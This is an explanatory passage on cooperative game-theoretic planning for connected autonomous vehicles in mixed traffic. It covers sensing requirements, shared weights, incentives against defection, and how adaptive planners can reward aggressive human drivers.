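The adaptive game's first requirement is that every vehicle within 80 metres, including those with human drivers, reports its position and speed without error. The game also assumes that no vehicle changes lane or destination as it approaches. Ordinary cars don't transmit such data, so an AV would have to measure their positions and speeds with its own sensors. Fang and colleagues name data privacy and cybersecurity as obstacles to using the method on open roads.

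*Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, distinguishes four ways to organise cooperation. A central coordinator can assign each vehicle its slot, vehicles can negotiate, they can follow an agreed protocol, or each can infer what the others will do and act accordingly. Only the last can include human drivers, because nobody can make them follow a protocol. The advice in the field test was much less binding than instructions under prescriptive cooperation, the strictest arrangement in the first edition of SAE's taxonomy, which a vehicle has to carry out.

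The vehicles also have to agree on the weights, because AVs that estimate driving styles differently may make conflicting plans. A single shared computation avoids this, but when the cars come from competing manufacturers, the choice of weights determines which company's customers have to wait.

Finally, each vehicle needs a reason not to defect. The 2023 study lists the usual conditions for a cooperative game: a coalition must achieve at least as much as its members would separately, and each member must end up better off than on its own. Its algorithm picks the passing order with the best total but doesn't check that each member is better off. That condition isn't met for the aggressive cars in the coalitional games or for car 2 in the example. Payments between cars or repeated encounters that even out the waiting could compensate them, but none of these planners includes either.

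When a vehicle doesn't follow the plan, the result depends on how quickly the others detect it. In one simulated scene, four connected AVs met four human drivers. The plan was for an AV to go through at 10 metres per second while an aggressive driver slowed down. The driver kept accelerating, and with fixed weights the two collided. When the weights were adaptive, the planner raised its estimate of how much the driver valued speed, and two AVs slowed down to let the driver through.

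That response prevents the crash but rewards the driver for ignoring the plan. Drivers who learn that connected AVs give way to anyone who looks aggressive have a good reason to look aggressive, and each one who does makes the cooperating cars wait instead. The simulated drivers had fixed preferences and couldn't learn this, so the success rates don't include the effect of such learning.
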